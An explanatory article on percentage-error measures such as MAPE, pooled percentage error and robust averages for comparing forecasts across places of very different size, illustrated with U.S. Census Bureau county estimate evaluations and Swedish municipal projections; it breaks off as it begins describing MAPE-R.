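# Percentage error as a measure for comparing forecasts across populations of very different sizes

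## How forecast error is measured in people and in percent

Percentage error is a forecast's error as a share of the actual value, such as a later census count or a week's reported cases. Demographers, epidemiologists and business forecasters use it to compare forecasts for places or products of very different sizes. U.S. counties are a good example for learning the measure because their populations vary so much.

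Los Angeles County is the largest of the 3,143 U.S. counties and county equivalents, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Around Four-Fifths of All U.S. Metro Areas Grew Between 2010 and 2020* (2021). It had 10,014,009 residents in the 2020 census, according to the local news site Hey SoCal (2021). That is about 156,000 times as many as Loving County, in west Texas, which had 64 in the same census, according to a table from the Texas Association of Counties. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Slow Growth Impacts Nation's Largest Counties Hardest* (2026) reports that the 50 counties with a million or more residents hold about 30% of the national population, while all the counties with fewer than 15,000 together hold about 2%.

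A 1% error in a forecast for Los Angeles County is about 100,000 people, more than 1,500 times the population of Loving County. Even the official figures for Los Angeles County in April 2020 differ by more than Loving County's population. The Census Bureau's yearly estimates start from a base of 10,017,414 for that month, which is 3,405 above the census count.

### Errors in people

The error of a forecast F, checked against an actual value A, is

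error = F − A

A forecast of 10 against an actual value of 8 has an error of +2, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. *Error measures*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, uses this convention and warns that statistics and machine learning commonly use the opposite one. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) subtracts the forecast from the actual value, so a positive error there means the forecast was too low.

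The absolute error, |F − A|, avoids this problem by dropping the sign. It is the distance between forecast and actual value, in people or cases. For n places, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of these distances:

MAE = (|F₁ − A₁| + |F₂ − A₂| + … + |Fₙ − Aₙ|) / n

The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the sign of each error so that positive and negative errors don't cancel. Errors of +2 and −2 give an MAE of 2, whereas their signed average is zero.

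An MAE is hard to interpret without knowing how large the actual values are. *Error measures* gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent if the actual values average 2,000 and poor if they average 30. This is not a problem when comparing two forecasters for one place, since both are forecasting the same values, but it becomes one when errors are averaged across places of different sizes.

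### Errors in percent

The percentage error divides the error by the actual value:

percentage error = (F − A) / A

A forecast of 10 has a percentage error of +25% if the actual value is 8. Percentage error is undefined for a place whose actual value is zero, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

Averaging the percentage errors with their signs removed gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), a measure of accuracy:

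MAPE = (|F₁ − A₁|/A₁ + … + |Fₙ − Aₙ|/Aₙ) / n

Hyndman and Koehler noted in 2006 that most textbooks recommended the MAPE, though they argued against it themselves. Keeping the signs on gives the mean signed percentage error, which demographers call MALPE, for mean algebraic percentage error. It measures bias, the tendency of a set of forecasts to run too high or too low:

mean signed percentage error = ((F₁ − A₁)/A₁ + … + (Fₙ − Aₙ)/Aₙ) / n

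The pooled percentage error, also called weighted MAPE, adds up all the absolute errors first and divides once, by the sum of the actual values:

pooled percentage error = (|F₁ − A₁| + … + |Fₙ − Aₙ|) / (A₁ + … + Aₙ)

A biased forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one. *Error measures* gives the example of a series of actual values that alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low, so it has no bias and an MAE of 1. A forecast that rises and falls with the series but is always 0.5 too low is biased, yet its MAE is only 0.5.

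In this example, the constant forecast of 11 is 10% too high when the actual value is 10 but only 8.3% too low when it is 12. Its mean signed percentage error is therefore about +0.8%, although its errors in units cancel exactly. An error of one unit is a larger percentage of a smaller actual value, and counties differ in size far more than 10 and 12 do.

### Two counties, one large and one small

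Suppose county A has 10,000,000 people and its forecast is wrong by 100,000, or 1%. County B has 1,000 people and its forecast is wrong by 100, or 10%.

The MAE is (100,000 + 100) / 2 = 50,050 people, and county A accounts for 99.9% of it. The MAPE is (1% + 10%) / 2 = 5.5%, with ten elevenths of it coming from county B. The pooled percentage error is 100,100 / 10,001,000, or just over 1%, almost exactly county A's own percentage error.

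None of these averages describes either county well, because neither county has an error near 50,050 people or 5.5%. Improving the forecast for one county at a time shows more clearly how each county's error affects each average.

| Forecasts | MAE (people) | MAPE | Pooled percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50,050 | 5.5% | 1.0009% |
| County A's error cut to 50,000 | 25,050 | 5.25% | 0.5009% |
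| County B's error cut to 50 | 50,025 | 3.0% | 1.0004% |

A forecaster judged by the MAE or the pooled percentage error can barely improve their score by working on county B. Under the MAPE, halving the error in county B improves the score ten times as much as halving the error in county A, though it reduces the error by only 50 people instead of 50,000.

The signed measure can also mislead. Suppose the forecast was 1% too low for county A and 10% too high for county B. Together, the two forecasts fall 99,900 people short of the actual total, but the mean signed percentage error is (−1% + 10%) / 2 = +4.5%, which taken alone suggests that the forecasts run too high.

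### What each average treats as equal

An error of one person adds the same amount to the MAE wherever that person lives. The MAPE instead weights all counties equally, so an error of 1% adds the same amount in any county, and an error of one person adds more in a small county than in a large one. One person is about 1.6% of the population of Loving County and about a hundred-thousandth of one percent of the population of Los Angeles County.

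Despite its name, the pooled percentage error sides with the MAE. Each absolute error is the place's absolute percentage error multiplied by its actual value, so the formula can be rewritten as

pooled percentage error = (A₁ × |F₁ − A₁|/A₁ + … + Aₙ × |Fₙ − Aₙ|/Aₙ) / (A₁ + … + Aₙ)

A pooled percentage error averages the same absolute percentage errors as the MAPE but weights each place by its actual value. The 50 largest US counties would have about 30% of the weight in a pooled percentage error over all counties, compared with about 1.6% in a MAPE.

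Dividing the top and bottom of the pooled formula by n shows that the pooled percentage error is the MAE divided by the average actual value. Over a fixed set of places, that average is the same for every forecaster, so the pooled percentage error ranks forecasters in the same order as the MAE. The percentage is easier to read, but the largest places still dominate it.

Other weights are possible. *Error measures* mentions weighting products by their cost or profit margin, and an auditor of county forecasts could weight each forecast by the public money that depends on it. The right weights depend on whether the audit is about people, places or money.

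### Why percentages suit counts and not temperatures

Percentage error is scale-free, which means that it stays the same when forecast and actual value are both multiplied by the same positive number c:

(cF − cA) / (cA) = (F − A) / A

*Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*, a paper in the journal *Operations Research*, applies the term to two large families of measures, one of which includes the MAPE. A percentage error is the same whether a demographer counts in people or in thousands of people. An error of 100 in a county of 1,000 and an error of 1,000,000 in a county of 10,000,000 are both 10%, but this does not show whether the two forecasts were equally hard to make.

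Adding the same number to the forecast and the actual value, unlike multiplying both by it, changes the percentage error, because the difference between them stays the same while the actual value it is divided by changes. The measure therefore needs a true zero, a point where there is none of the thing being measured, and zero degrees Celsius is not such a point. A forecast of 11°C is 10% too high if the actual temperature is 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 51.8 and 50 degrees, and the error is 3.6%. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, list this as a limit of the MAPE and add that economic and demographic data typically do have a meaningful zero.

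Percentage error works for counts of residents or cases but is less reliable for changes in those counts, which can be negative. The U.S. Census Bureau estimates that Los Angeles County lost 53,934 residents between July 2024 and July 2025. A forecast change of −50,000 would have been too high by 3,934 people, but dividing that error by −53,934 gives a percentage error of −7.3%, which would normally mean the forecast was too low.

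### Too low by at most 100%

Population and case forecasts cannot be negative, so the lowest possible percentage error is that of a zero forecast, (0 − A) / A = −100%, where A is the actual value. There is no upper limit. For Loving County, with an actual population of 64, a forecast of 640 would be 900% too high. A forecast of half the actual value has an error of −50% and a forecast of double the actual value has an error of +100%, though both are wrong by a factor of two.

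Armstrong and Collopy count this against the MAPE, because it puts the heavier penalty on forecasts that are too high. It also affects what a forecaster should report. Suppose that a county will have either 50 or 200 cases next week, with equal chances. In cases, a forecast of 50, of 125 or of 200 has the same expected absolute error, 75. In percentages the three are far apart:

| Forecast | Error if 50 cases occur | Error if 200 cases occur | Expected absolute percentage error |
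|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | −75% | 37.5% |
| 125 | +150% | −37.5% | 93.75% |
| 200 | +300% | 0% | 150% |

A forecaster who knows that the MAPE will decide the ranking does best by reporting 50, the lowest possible number. *Error measures* also concludes that the MAPE gives forecasters an incentive to aim low. This matters a great deal if a hospital uses the forecast to decide how many beds to keep free.

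One attempt to fix percentage error divides the error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. Swapping the two numbers then leaves the size of the error unchanged. With ordinary percentage error, a forecast of 10 against an actual value of 8 is off by +25%, while a forecast of 8 against an actual value of 10 is off by −20%. But the fix reverses the imbalance, so a forecast that is too low now has a larger error than one that is too high by the same amount. *Error measures* gives the example of an actual value of 10, for which a forecast of 9 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 11 has an error of 9.5%.

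### What an audit of forecasts needs

An audit of forecasts checks a set of forecasts against the actual values once they are known. It may aim to find out which forecaster did best, or whether some places or groups of people get worse forecasts than others. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, divides the evaluation of forecasting methods into testing assumptions, testing data and methods, replicating outputs and assessing outputs, and says that methods should be compared with reasonable alternatives. The audits discussed here mostly assess outputs. They also need genuine forecasts because, as *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a textbook chapter, explains, a model's fit to the data used to build it is not a reliable guide to how it will do on new data.

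An audit that compares places needs a measure that means the same thing in each of them. The forecast error for county A above is a thousand times larger than county B's when measured in people, but only a tenth as large when measured in percent. An auditor who measures error in people to check whether small counties get poorer forecasts will nearly always find that they get better ones, simply because they have fewer people.

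Ranking forecasters across many places runs into the same problem, and it has misled researchers. Armstrong and Collopy describe a case from the M-competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 data series and published its results in 1982. The statistician Arnold Zellner named one method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors even more weight than they have in the MAE. Christopher Chatfield later re-examined the data and showed that just five of the 1,001 series dominated the rankings.

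Armstrong and Collopy then ran their own test on 191 of the series. They ranked the same forecasting methods on separate subsamples and measured how far the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.20 when they ranked methods by root mean square error and 0.50 when they used the MAPE. The MAPE therefore gave steadier rankings, though 0.50 is only moderate agreement.

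There is a case for measuring error in people rather than in percent. Armstrong and Collopy concede that percentages have no obvious implications for decisions, since the cost of a wrong forecast usually depends on its size in real units. A state with 100,000 more children than it expected has to build schools for them, even if the forecast was only 1% out. The MAE is the more natural measure for a question about total cost.

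In August 2021, the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Results Released Today Are Generally in Line With Expectations* compared the bureau's April 2020 population estimates with the new census counts. It gives the differences first in people and then in percent, because percentages help to show patterns among smaller counties as well as larger ones. The estimate and the count were less than 1,000 people apart in 69.1% of counties and Puerto Rico municipios, and within 2% of each other in 53.8% of counties. These are very different tests for a large county and a small one. To come within 1,000 people, an estimate for Los Angeles County has to be accurate to about 0.01%, while an estimate of 1,000 for Loving County would pass. To come within 2%, the Los Angeles estimate can be off by about 200,000 people and the Loving County estimate by only one.

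## Official county population estimates checked against the census

The August 2021 comparison was part of a routine in which the Census Bureau estimates each county's population every year and checks the estimates against a new census once a decade. *Evaluation Estimates*, the Bureau's web page collecting these checks, notes that the Bureau typically interprets differences between estimates and counts as error in the estimates. The census count therefore serves as the actual value and the estimate as the forecast, although the Bureau bases its estimates on records of past events.

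Governments distributed over $200 billion in funding a year with the help of population estimates, according to *Evaluation of 2000 Subcounty Population Estimates*, a Bureau working paper presented in 2002.

### How the Bureau makes its estimates

Yowell and Devine (2013), in *Evaluating Current and Alternative Methods to Produce 2010 County Population Estimates*, describe the Bureau's method for counties. It starts from the last census count and adds the changes since then:

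estimate = last census count + births − deaths + net international migration + net domestic migration

Data on births and deaths come from official registrations. Migration data come from federal income tax returns, enrolment in Medicare (the public health insurance for older people) and the American Community Survey, a large household survey that the Bureau runs all year. The Bureau then adjusts the county figures to add up to its national total.

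The main alternative counts homes instead of people:

estimate = housing units × share occupied × persons per household + residents of group quarters

Group quarters are places such as prisons, barracks and student dormitories. If a county has 4,000 homes, 90% of them occupied, with an average of 2.5 people per occupied home, and another 300 people live in group quarters, its estimated population is 9,300.

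### How census coverage affects the check

A census misses some people and counts others twice. If it does so to the same extent every time, the estimates are not affected, because they start from one census and the Bureau checks them against the next. But a change in coverage between the two censuses looks like an error in the estimates.

Suppose a county has 10,000 residents throughout the decade. The first census misses 3% of them and counts 9,700, and the second misses 1% and counts 9,900. A demographer who starts from the first count and correctly finds that the population has not changed will estimate 9,700, an error of −2% when checked against the second count. Yowell and Devine acknowledge that they cannot separate real population change from change in census coverage, and assume that all the change between the 2000 and 2010 counts was real.

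The U.S. Census Bureau measures census coverage with the Post-Enumeration Survey, a separate sample survey taken afterward. The net coverage error is the census count minus the survey's estimate, as a percentage of that estimate. The Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) stresses that neither the census nor the survey gives a true count.

Correcting the census for miscounts can considerably change the errors of the estimates, as it does for New York and Texas. Hartley, Perry and Rogers (2021), in *A Preliminary Analysis of U.S. and State-Level Results From the 2020 Census*, found that New York's count was 818,876 above its estimate and Texas's was 140,962 below. According to the Santa Fe New Mexican's *Review reveals census miscounts*, the Bureau's survey later suggested that the census had counted about 695,000 too many people in New York and about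 570,000 too few in Texas.

| State | Estimate for April 2020 | Census count | Error against the count | Error against the corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 19,382,373 | 20,201,249 | −4.1% | −0.6% |
| Texas | 29,286,467 | 29,145,505 | +0.5% | −1.4% |

After this correction, most of New York's apparent error disappears, and the Texas estimate, which had looked slightly too high, turns out to have been too low. The survey is imprecise. Its range for New York's overcount is 382,000 to 1 million, so the state's estimate might have been anything from 437,000 too low to 181,000 too high. The Texas estimate is too low at both ends of the survey's range. The 2020 survey produced no figures for individual counties, so nobody can make the same correction for them.

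The check is also somewhat circular. The U.S. Census Bureau used its population estimates as one of two benchmarks for judging the quality of the 2020 census before releasing the results (U.S. Census Bureau, *Using Demographic Benchmarks to Help Evaluate 2020 Census Results*, 2021), so a difference between an estimate and the census count can be treated as evidence of error in either one.

### Five sets of estimates for 2010

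Yowell and Devine compared several ways of estimating county populations for April 2010. They chose their measures beforehand with state demographers and outside researchers, so that nobody could pick a measure to suit the results. The measures were the MAPE, the mean signed percentage error, the root mean square error (RMSE), the number of counties with errors above 5% and above 10%, and the total absolute error of shares.

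The error of shares compares each county's share of the estimated national population with its share of the counted one. If F and A without subscripts are the national totals,

error of shares = |F₁/F − A₁/A| + … + |Fₙ/F − Aₙ/A|

This measure suits an agency that divides a fixed sum of money by population, because a county's payment depends only on its share of the population. When the two national totals are equal, the formula reduces to the pooled percentage error, so large counties have most of the weight here too.

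*Evaluation of 2000 Subcounty Population Estimates* uses two invented counties of 10,000 people to show how much MAPE can differ from the error of shares. The first county has one area with a single resident and another with 9,999. The estimates are 2 and 9,999, so one extra person produces a MAPE of 50%. The second county has two areas with 5,000 residents each, and the estimate for each is 10,000. The MAPE is 100%, but the error of shares is zero because each area still has half of the total.

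The national comparison included two versions of the records method. Local governments can challenge their estimates, and only one version includes the challenges that the Bureau accepted and the special censuses that localities had requested. Two of the housing methods take their occupancy rates and household sizes from five years of American Community Survey data, and one takes them from the 2000 census.

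| Method | MAPE | Mean signed percentage error | Counties off by more than 5% | Counties off by more than 10% | Error of shares | RMSE (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, with challenges | 3.10% | −1.59% | 558 | 110 | 0.0202 | 7,739 |
| Records, without challenges | 2.91% | −1.28% | 504 | 103 | 0.0181 | 7,192 |
| Housing, survey rates | 5.80% | −2.81% | 1,365 | 518 | 0.0306 | 19,676 |
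| Housing, survey rates, adjusted to state totals | 5.17% | +0.58% | 1,204 | 414 | 0.0271 | 7,925 |
| Housing, 2000 census rates | 6.38% | +4.71% | 1,584 | 608 | 0.0321 | 13,173 |

The records method without challenges comes first on every measure but one. Its error of shares of 0.0181 means that about 0.9% of the population, or 2.8 million people, would have to move to another county to make the estimated shares match the counted ones. (The sum counts each of them twice, once in the county with too many people and once in the county with too few.)

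The exception is the mean signed percentage error, on which the housing method adjusted to state totals does best. Its errors average +0.58% because large positive and negative errors offset each other, and 1,204 of its county estimates are off by more than 5%. An auditor who looked only at bias would choose this method despite its much larger typical error.

The choice of measure matters more further down the table. The housing method with 2000 census rates has the worst MAPE, but the unadjusted method with survey rates has the worst RMSE. Adjusting the survey-based estimates to state totals cuts their RMSE by 60% but their MAPE by only 11%. Most of the benefit goes to large counties. In those with more than 500,000 people, the adjustment reduces the MAPE from 4.86% to 2.02%. The adjusted housing method's RMSE is only 10% higher than that of the best records method, but its MAPE is 78% higher.

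In 73 of the 129 counties with challenges, the original estimate was closer to the census count than the revised one. This is surprising, because a local government presumably knows its own area well. For challenges in the 2000s, the Bureau used the housing method with occupancy rates and household sizes from the 2000 census. Both had fallen by 2010, so this method tended to give figures that were too high. Until 2008, when the Bureau added people to an area that challenged its estimate, it also subtracted them from all the other areas, which lowered their estimates.

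The version with challenges was more accurate for the national total, however, at 0.10% below the 2010 count, compared with 0.34% below for the version without them. The later challenges added people to a national total that was too low, even though they made the typical county estimate slightly worse.

### Which counties decide the result

Yowell and Devine also break the results down by county population in 2000. These are the figures for the records method without challenges:

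| Population in 2000 | Counties | MAPE | Mean signed percentage error | RMSE (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 294 | 6.11% | −3.69% | 232 |
| 5,000 to 9,999 | 404 | 3.95% | −2.25% | 428 |
| 10,000 to 19,999 | 652 | 3.07% | −1.29% | 667 |
| 20,000 to 64,999 | 1,047 | 2.38% | −0.82% | 1,401 |
| 65,000 to 99,999 | 222 | 1.94% | −0.47% | 2,433 |
| 100,000 to 249,999 | 292 | 1.65% | −0.44% | 4,254 |
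| 250,000 to 499,999 | 120 | 1.47% | −0.51% | 8,546 |
| 500,000 or more | 112 | 1.50% | −0.19% | 35,951 |

The 112 largest counties account for 89% of the total squared error behind the national RMSE but for less than 2% of the national MAPE. The 294 smallest account for about a fifth of the MAPE, although they held only 0.27% of the population. The records method ranks best on both measures because it beats the alternatives in every size class. A method that did well only in large counties would be much less likely to rank the same on both.

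Population size also affects comparisons over time. From 2000 to 2010, the MAPE of the official estimates fell from 3.36% to 3.10%, but the average error in counties with fewer than 10,000 people rose slightly.

### Towns and villages in 2000

The Bureau also estimates the populations of places below county level, such as cities, villages and townships. For 2000 it divided each county's estimated population among them, using building permits, mobile home shipments and estimates of lost housing. *Evaluation of 2000 Subcounty Population Estimates* compared the estimates for 40,630 of these places with the census and found a MAPE of 12.4%.

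| Population in 1990 | Places | MAPE of the 2000 estimates | MAPE of the unchanged 1990 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 3,572 | 35.1% | 30.9% |
| 100 to 499 | 10,590 | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| 500 to 999 | 6,661 | 10.6% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 to 2,499 | 8,085 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 2,500 to 4,999 | 4,375 | 7.5% | 11.2% |
| 5,000 to 9,999 | 3,083 | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| 10,000 to 24,999 | 2,493 | 5.2% | 10.6% |
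| 25,000 to 49,999 | 987 | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 505 | 4.0% | 9.4% |
| 100,000 or more | 279 | 4.3% | 9.1% |

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is highest, at 35.1%, for places with fewer than 100 people and lowest, at 4.0%, for those with 50,000 to 100,000. Places with fewer than 1,000 people contribute more than 70% of the overall MAPE of 12.4%. They make up half of the list but held only 1.3% of the population.

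The last column shows the results if the Bureau had reused the 1990 counts. For places under 500 people, the old counts had a lower MAPE than the new estimates, and the paper asks whether producing estimates for small places can be justified. But in the class from 100 to 499 people, the new estimate was closer than the old count in 51.6% of places. Since the estimates still had the higher MAPE, the margin between the two errors must have been larger, on average, where the old count was closer than where the new estimate was.

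Shrinking places were the hardest to estimate. Those that lost more than 15% of their residents had a MAPE of 45.6%, and 97.3% of their estimates were too high. Places that grew by 50% or more had a MAPE of 25.8%, and most of their estimates were too low. The estimates tended to miss part of the change in both groups, but only overestimates could be off by more than 100%.

This asymmetry also distorted the measure of bias. Exactly half of the estimates were too high, and the Bureau's estimate of the national population was 2.4% too low. Yet the mean signed percentage error across all the places was +3.4%, which would suggest that the estimates tended to be too high.

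### The 2020 comparison and Loving County

According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 53.8% of county estimates were within 2% of the census count in 2020, up from 47.4% in 2010. The share of counties off by more than 5% fell from 17.8% (558 counties) in the official 2010 series to 15.2% in 2020. The 2020 figures include Puerto Rico and the 2010 figures do not, so the comparison is not exact.

The estimates were closer to the count in more counties in 2020 than in 2010, but further off for the country as a whole. Hartley and colleagues report that the national count was 2.1 million, or 0.6%, above the estimate in 2020, compared with 0.1% above in 2010. In the Northeast, the 2020 count was 3.0% above the estimate. Census coverage may explain part of this gap, as it does in New York.

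Hartley and colleagues subtract the estimate from the count and divide by the estimate, the reverse of what Yowell and Devine do. The choice of divisor usually makes little difference. Arizona's 2010 estimate was 262,341 too high, which is 4.1% of the count and 3.9% of the estimate. For a very small county, the two percentages can be very different.

Vivid Maps' *U.S. Population Change by County Mapped* lists Loving County's population as 64 in 2000 and 181 in 2020. But 64 is the 2020 census count, so 181 is probably the Bureau's 2020 estimate. If so, the estimate was 117 people too high, which is 183% of the count or 65% of the estimate.

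Averaged over 3,143 counties, this one error would add about 0.04 people to the MAE and 0.06 percentage points to the MAPE. Averaged over only the smallest size class, which had 294 counties in 2010, it would raise the MAPE by 0.6 points. This sensitivity is one reason some demographers correct their averages for outliers. A count of errors above 2% would include Loving County once, however large its error.

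In 2010, the estimate for Loving County was 57 and the census count was 82. That error of −30.5% was the largest negative percentage error of any county that year. The largest positive one, +45.6%, was in Kalawao County, Hawaii, where the estimate was 131 and the count was 90. The two errors were 25 and 41 people.

### Municipal projections in Sweden

Demographers still use the same two percentage measures. Niedomysl (2025), in *Navigating demographic uncertainty*, used them to evaluate population projections that 26 of Sweden's major municipalities made between 2010 and 2022. The MAPE was 1.79% after five years and 3.29% after ten. The mean signed percentage error was +0.28% after five years and −2.17% after ten.

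The MAPE can be split into the part that comes from projections that were too high, which is half the sum of the MAPE and the mean signed percentage error, and the part that comes from projections that were too low, which is half the difference. After five years, projections that were too high contributed 1.0 points and those that were too low contributed 0.8. After ten years, the contributions were 0.6 and 2.7 points, so projections that were too low accounted for more than 80% of the MAPE.

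Niedomysl also found that the municipalities tended to overestimate births and deaths and to underestimate migration in both directions. Such errors partly cancel in the total population, because overestimating births raises the forecast total and overestimating deaths lowers it. A municipality can therefore have a small error in the total even if it got the components wrong. The errors for newborns were notably higher than for the population as a whole.

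The Swedish ten-year figure of 3.29% is close to the 3.10% for U.S. counties in 2010, but the two can't be used to compare skill. The Swedish municipalities were forecasting, while the Census Bureau was using records of the decade that had just passed. The Swedish study also covers only major municipalities, while the U.S. average includes hundreds of counties with fewer than 5,000 people.

### Why percentage error still depends on size

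Dividing the error by the population removes the units, but it removes the effect of size only if errors grow in proportion to the population. If a place has N residents and its estimate is wrong by e people, how e/N changes with N depends on where the error comes from.

When errors are proportional to population, the percentage error is the same in places of every size. In the housing method, for example, an average household size that is 2% too high makes the estimated household population 2% too high in both a village and a city. Percentage error is a fair way to compare places with errors of this kind.

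**Independent random events.** Suppose each of the N residents independently moves away with probability p, and that the demographer knows p exactly. The best estimate of the number who leave is Np. The actual number varies around it with a standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, of √(Np(1 − p)). As a share of the original population, the typical error is

√(Np(1 − p)) / N = √(p(1 − p)) / √N

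The percentage error is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so it halves when the population quadruples. With p = 5%, it is about 2.2% for 100 residents, 0.22% for 10,000 and 0.02% for a million. The percentage error for the smallest place is a hundred times that for the largest, even though no one could have made a better estimate for the smallest place.

People often move as families, which makes the errors larger. If people move in households of three and each household decides independently, the typical percentage error is √3, or about 1.7, times as large as it would be if each person decided independently. It is still inversely proportional to the square root of the population.

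If the error e is the same number of people everywhere, a place with ten times the population N has a tenth of the percentage error, e/N.

The Census Bureau deliberately added an error of this kind to the 2020 census. It made small random changes to the counts, including the county totals, so that no one could work out individual answers from the published tables. The average change is between 1.6 and 1.9 people at every county size. For Loving County, that is 2.5% to 3.0% of the 64 residents in the published count. For a county of 10,000 it is less than 0.02%, and for Los Angeles County it is about 0.00002%. The changes also make the true count for Loving County slightly uncertain. If it were 62 or 66, the error of an estimate of 181 would be +192% or +174% instead of +183%.

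The noise is less uniform for census blocks, the smallest areas for which the U.S. Census Bureau publishes counts. According to a Bureau fact sheet, the average change was 4.8 people, based on 2010 data. The change was between a loss of 11 people and a gain of 10 in 90% of all blocks, but between a loss of 73 and a gain of 2 in 90% of blocks with nearly 2,000 people. The changes can be larger in bigger blocks, but the percentage error falls as block population rises.

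Real estimates mix all three kinds of error. The 2010 county results give a rough idea of the mixture, because counties in the class from 250,000 to 499,999 people are 50 times as large as those in the class from 5,000 to 9,999. The smaller class had a MAPE of 3.95%, and each kind of error on its own would imply a different MAPE for the larger class.

| Pattern | Increase in the error in people | MAPE in the larger class |
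|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 50 times | 3.95% |
| Independent random events | 7 times | 0.56% |
| Constant size | none | 0.08% |
| Actual 2010 result | 20 times (RMSE) | 1.47% |

The actual result lies between what proportional errors and independent errors would produce. Chance moves by individuals can explain little of the error. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, the typical error from such moves is at most 0.7% in a county of 5,000 and 0.1% in a county of 250,000, well below the MAPEs in the table. Much of the rest probably comes from faulty records and from events that affect many people at once. For example, a new prison with 500 inmates adds 10% to the population of a county of 5,000 but 0.2% to that of a county of 250,000.

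An auditor working with plain percentages should compare counties of similar size. In 2010, a mean absolute percentage error of 4% was normal for counties of 5,000 to 9,999 people, but it would have been nearly three times the average for counties of 250,000 to 499,999. Statisticians can also transform the data to even out differences in variance.

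## Ten-year county forecasts and the pull of a few large errors

Even among counties of similar size, the absolute percentage errors of forecasts are usually right-skewed, meaning that most cluster at the low end and a few are far larger. An absolute percentage error cannot be less than zero, but it has no upper limit.

Suppose a demographer makes ten-year forecasts for eight counties, and the absolute percentage errors are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 160%. The MAPE is 200/8 = 25%, more than twice the error in any of the first seven counties. The eighth county accounts for four fifths of it, and without that county the MAPE would be 5.7%. An error above 100% means the forecast was too high, so if the eighth county had 1,000 residents, its forecast was 2,600.

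### Averages that resist large errors

The median is the middle error when the errors are ranked by size. With eight counties, it is halfway between the fourth and fifth errors, at 5.5%.

The geometric mean multiplies the n errors together and takes the nth root:

geometric mean = (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 8 × 12 × 160)^(1/8) ≈ 7.6%

M-estimators are a third option. The ordinary mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance from all the errors, and squaring gives distant errors a lot of influence. An M-estimator replaces the square with a function that grows more slowly. In one simple version, every error beyond a chosen distance from the centre has the same influence as an error at exactly that distance. If the chosen distance is 5 percentage points, the errors of 12% and 160% have equal influence, and the centre is 6.3%.

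Changing one error at a time shows what each average responds to.

| Average | Original errors | Largest error doubled to 320% | Smallest error cut from 2% to 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (MAPE) | 25% | 45% | 24.8% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean | 7.6% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| M-estimator | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The median does not change in either case. Coleman (2025), in *Total Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, treats this as a defect, on the view that a reasonable summary should get worse whenever any one forecast does. Coleman proves that the median fails this requirement. Trimmed averages, which leave out a fixed share of the largest and smallest errors, also fail it.

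The geometric mean, in contrast, responds too strongly to very small errors. In a county of 10,000 people, cutting an error from 2% to 0.02% means missing by 2 people instead of 200. That improvement lowers the geometric mean of all eight counties' errors by more than 40%. If one forecast is exactly right, the geometric mean is zero, however bad the other seven are. Coleman concludes that this rules it out as a useful measure of accuracy.

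### Does the MAPE overstate error?

In *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*, Tayman and Swanson (1999) argued that demographers should stop relying on the MAPE alone. They questioned its validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. They argued on logical grounds, and from a sample of county forecasts, that the MAPE overstates the error in a set of population forecasts. Dividing each error by the average of the forecast and actual values did not solve the problem. M-estimators overstated the error less but are harder to interpret, so Tayman and Swanson also suggested transforming the errors before averaging them.

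Whether the MAPE overstates error depends on what it is used for. In the eight-county example, 25% is the correct mean, and it is misleading only if readers take it for the error in a typical county, as many probably do.

Rayer tested how much a few large errors affect the MAPE in practice, using U.S. census counts from 1900 to 2000 for counties whose boundaries had changed little. *Population forecast accuracy* (Rayer 2007) compared the MAPE with the median and an M-estimator for many methods that extend past trends. In a companion paper, *Assessing the Accuracy of Trend Extrapolation Methods for Population Projections*, Rayer (2004) found that the MAPE was on average 30–40% higher than the median, and that the median and the M-estimator gave practically the same results.

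Apart from rare cases in which extreme errors made the MAPE meaningless, Rayer found no instance where another summary measure would have led to a fundamentally different evaluation of the forecasts. This suggests that a demographer using the MAPE to choose between forecasting methods would seldom have gone wrong, although it does not show that every measure ranked the methods identically.

The rare cases came from the exponential method, which assumes that a county will keep growing or shrinking at the same percentage rate as in the recent past:

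forecast = latest population × (latest population / earlier population)^(years ahead / years of past data)

If a county grew from 500 to 5,000 people in ten years, an exponential forecast would give it 500 million people fifty years later. If the forecast used twenty years of past data instead, and the population was also 500 at the start of that period, it would fall to about 1.6 million, which is still absurd. In the 2004 paper, the MAPE of the fifty-year exponential forecasts was in the millions of percent with ten years of past data. It fell below 10,000% with twenty years and to 612% with forty.

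The median error gave more sensible figures for these forecasts, but it also hid the few very large errors. Rayer notes that it fell only slightly when the method used more than ten years of data, although the extra data removed the most extreme forecasts. A planner in one of the fast-growing counties would have needed to know about that improvement. Rayer still used the median for the rest of that paper because robust measures are more useful for comparisons, but left open whether the MAPE overstates error or the robust measures understate it.

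### How MAPE-R works

MAPE-R, short for "MAPE rescaled", is meant to reduce the influence of large errors without discarding any of them. It grew out of the transformations that Tayman and colleagues examined in *In search of the ideal measure of accuracy for subnational demographic forecasts* (1999). The calculation has four steps.

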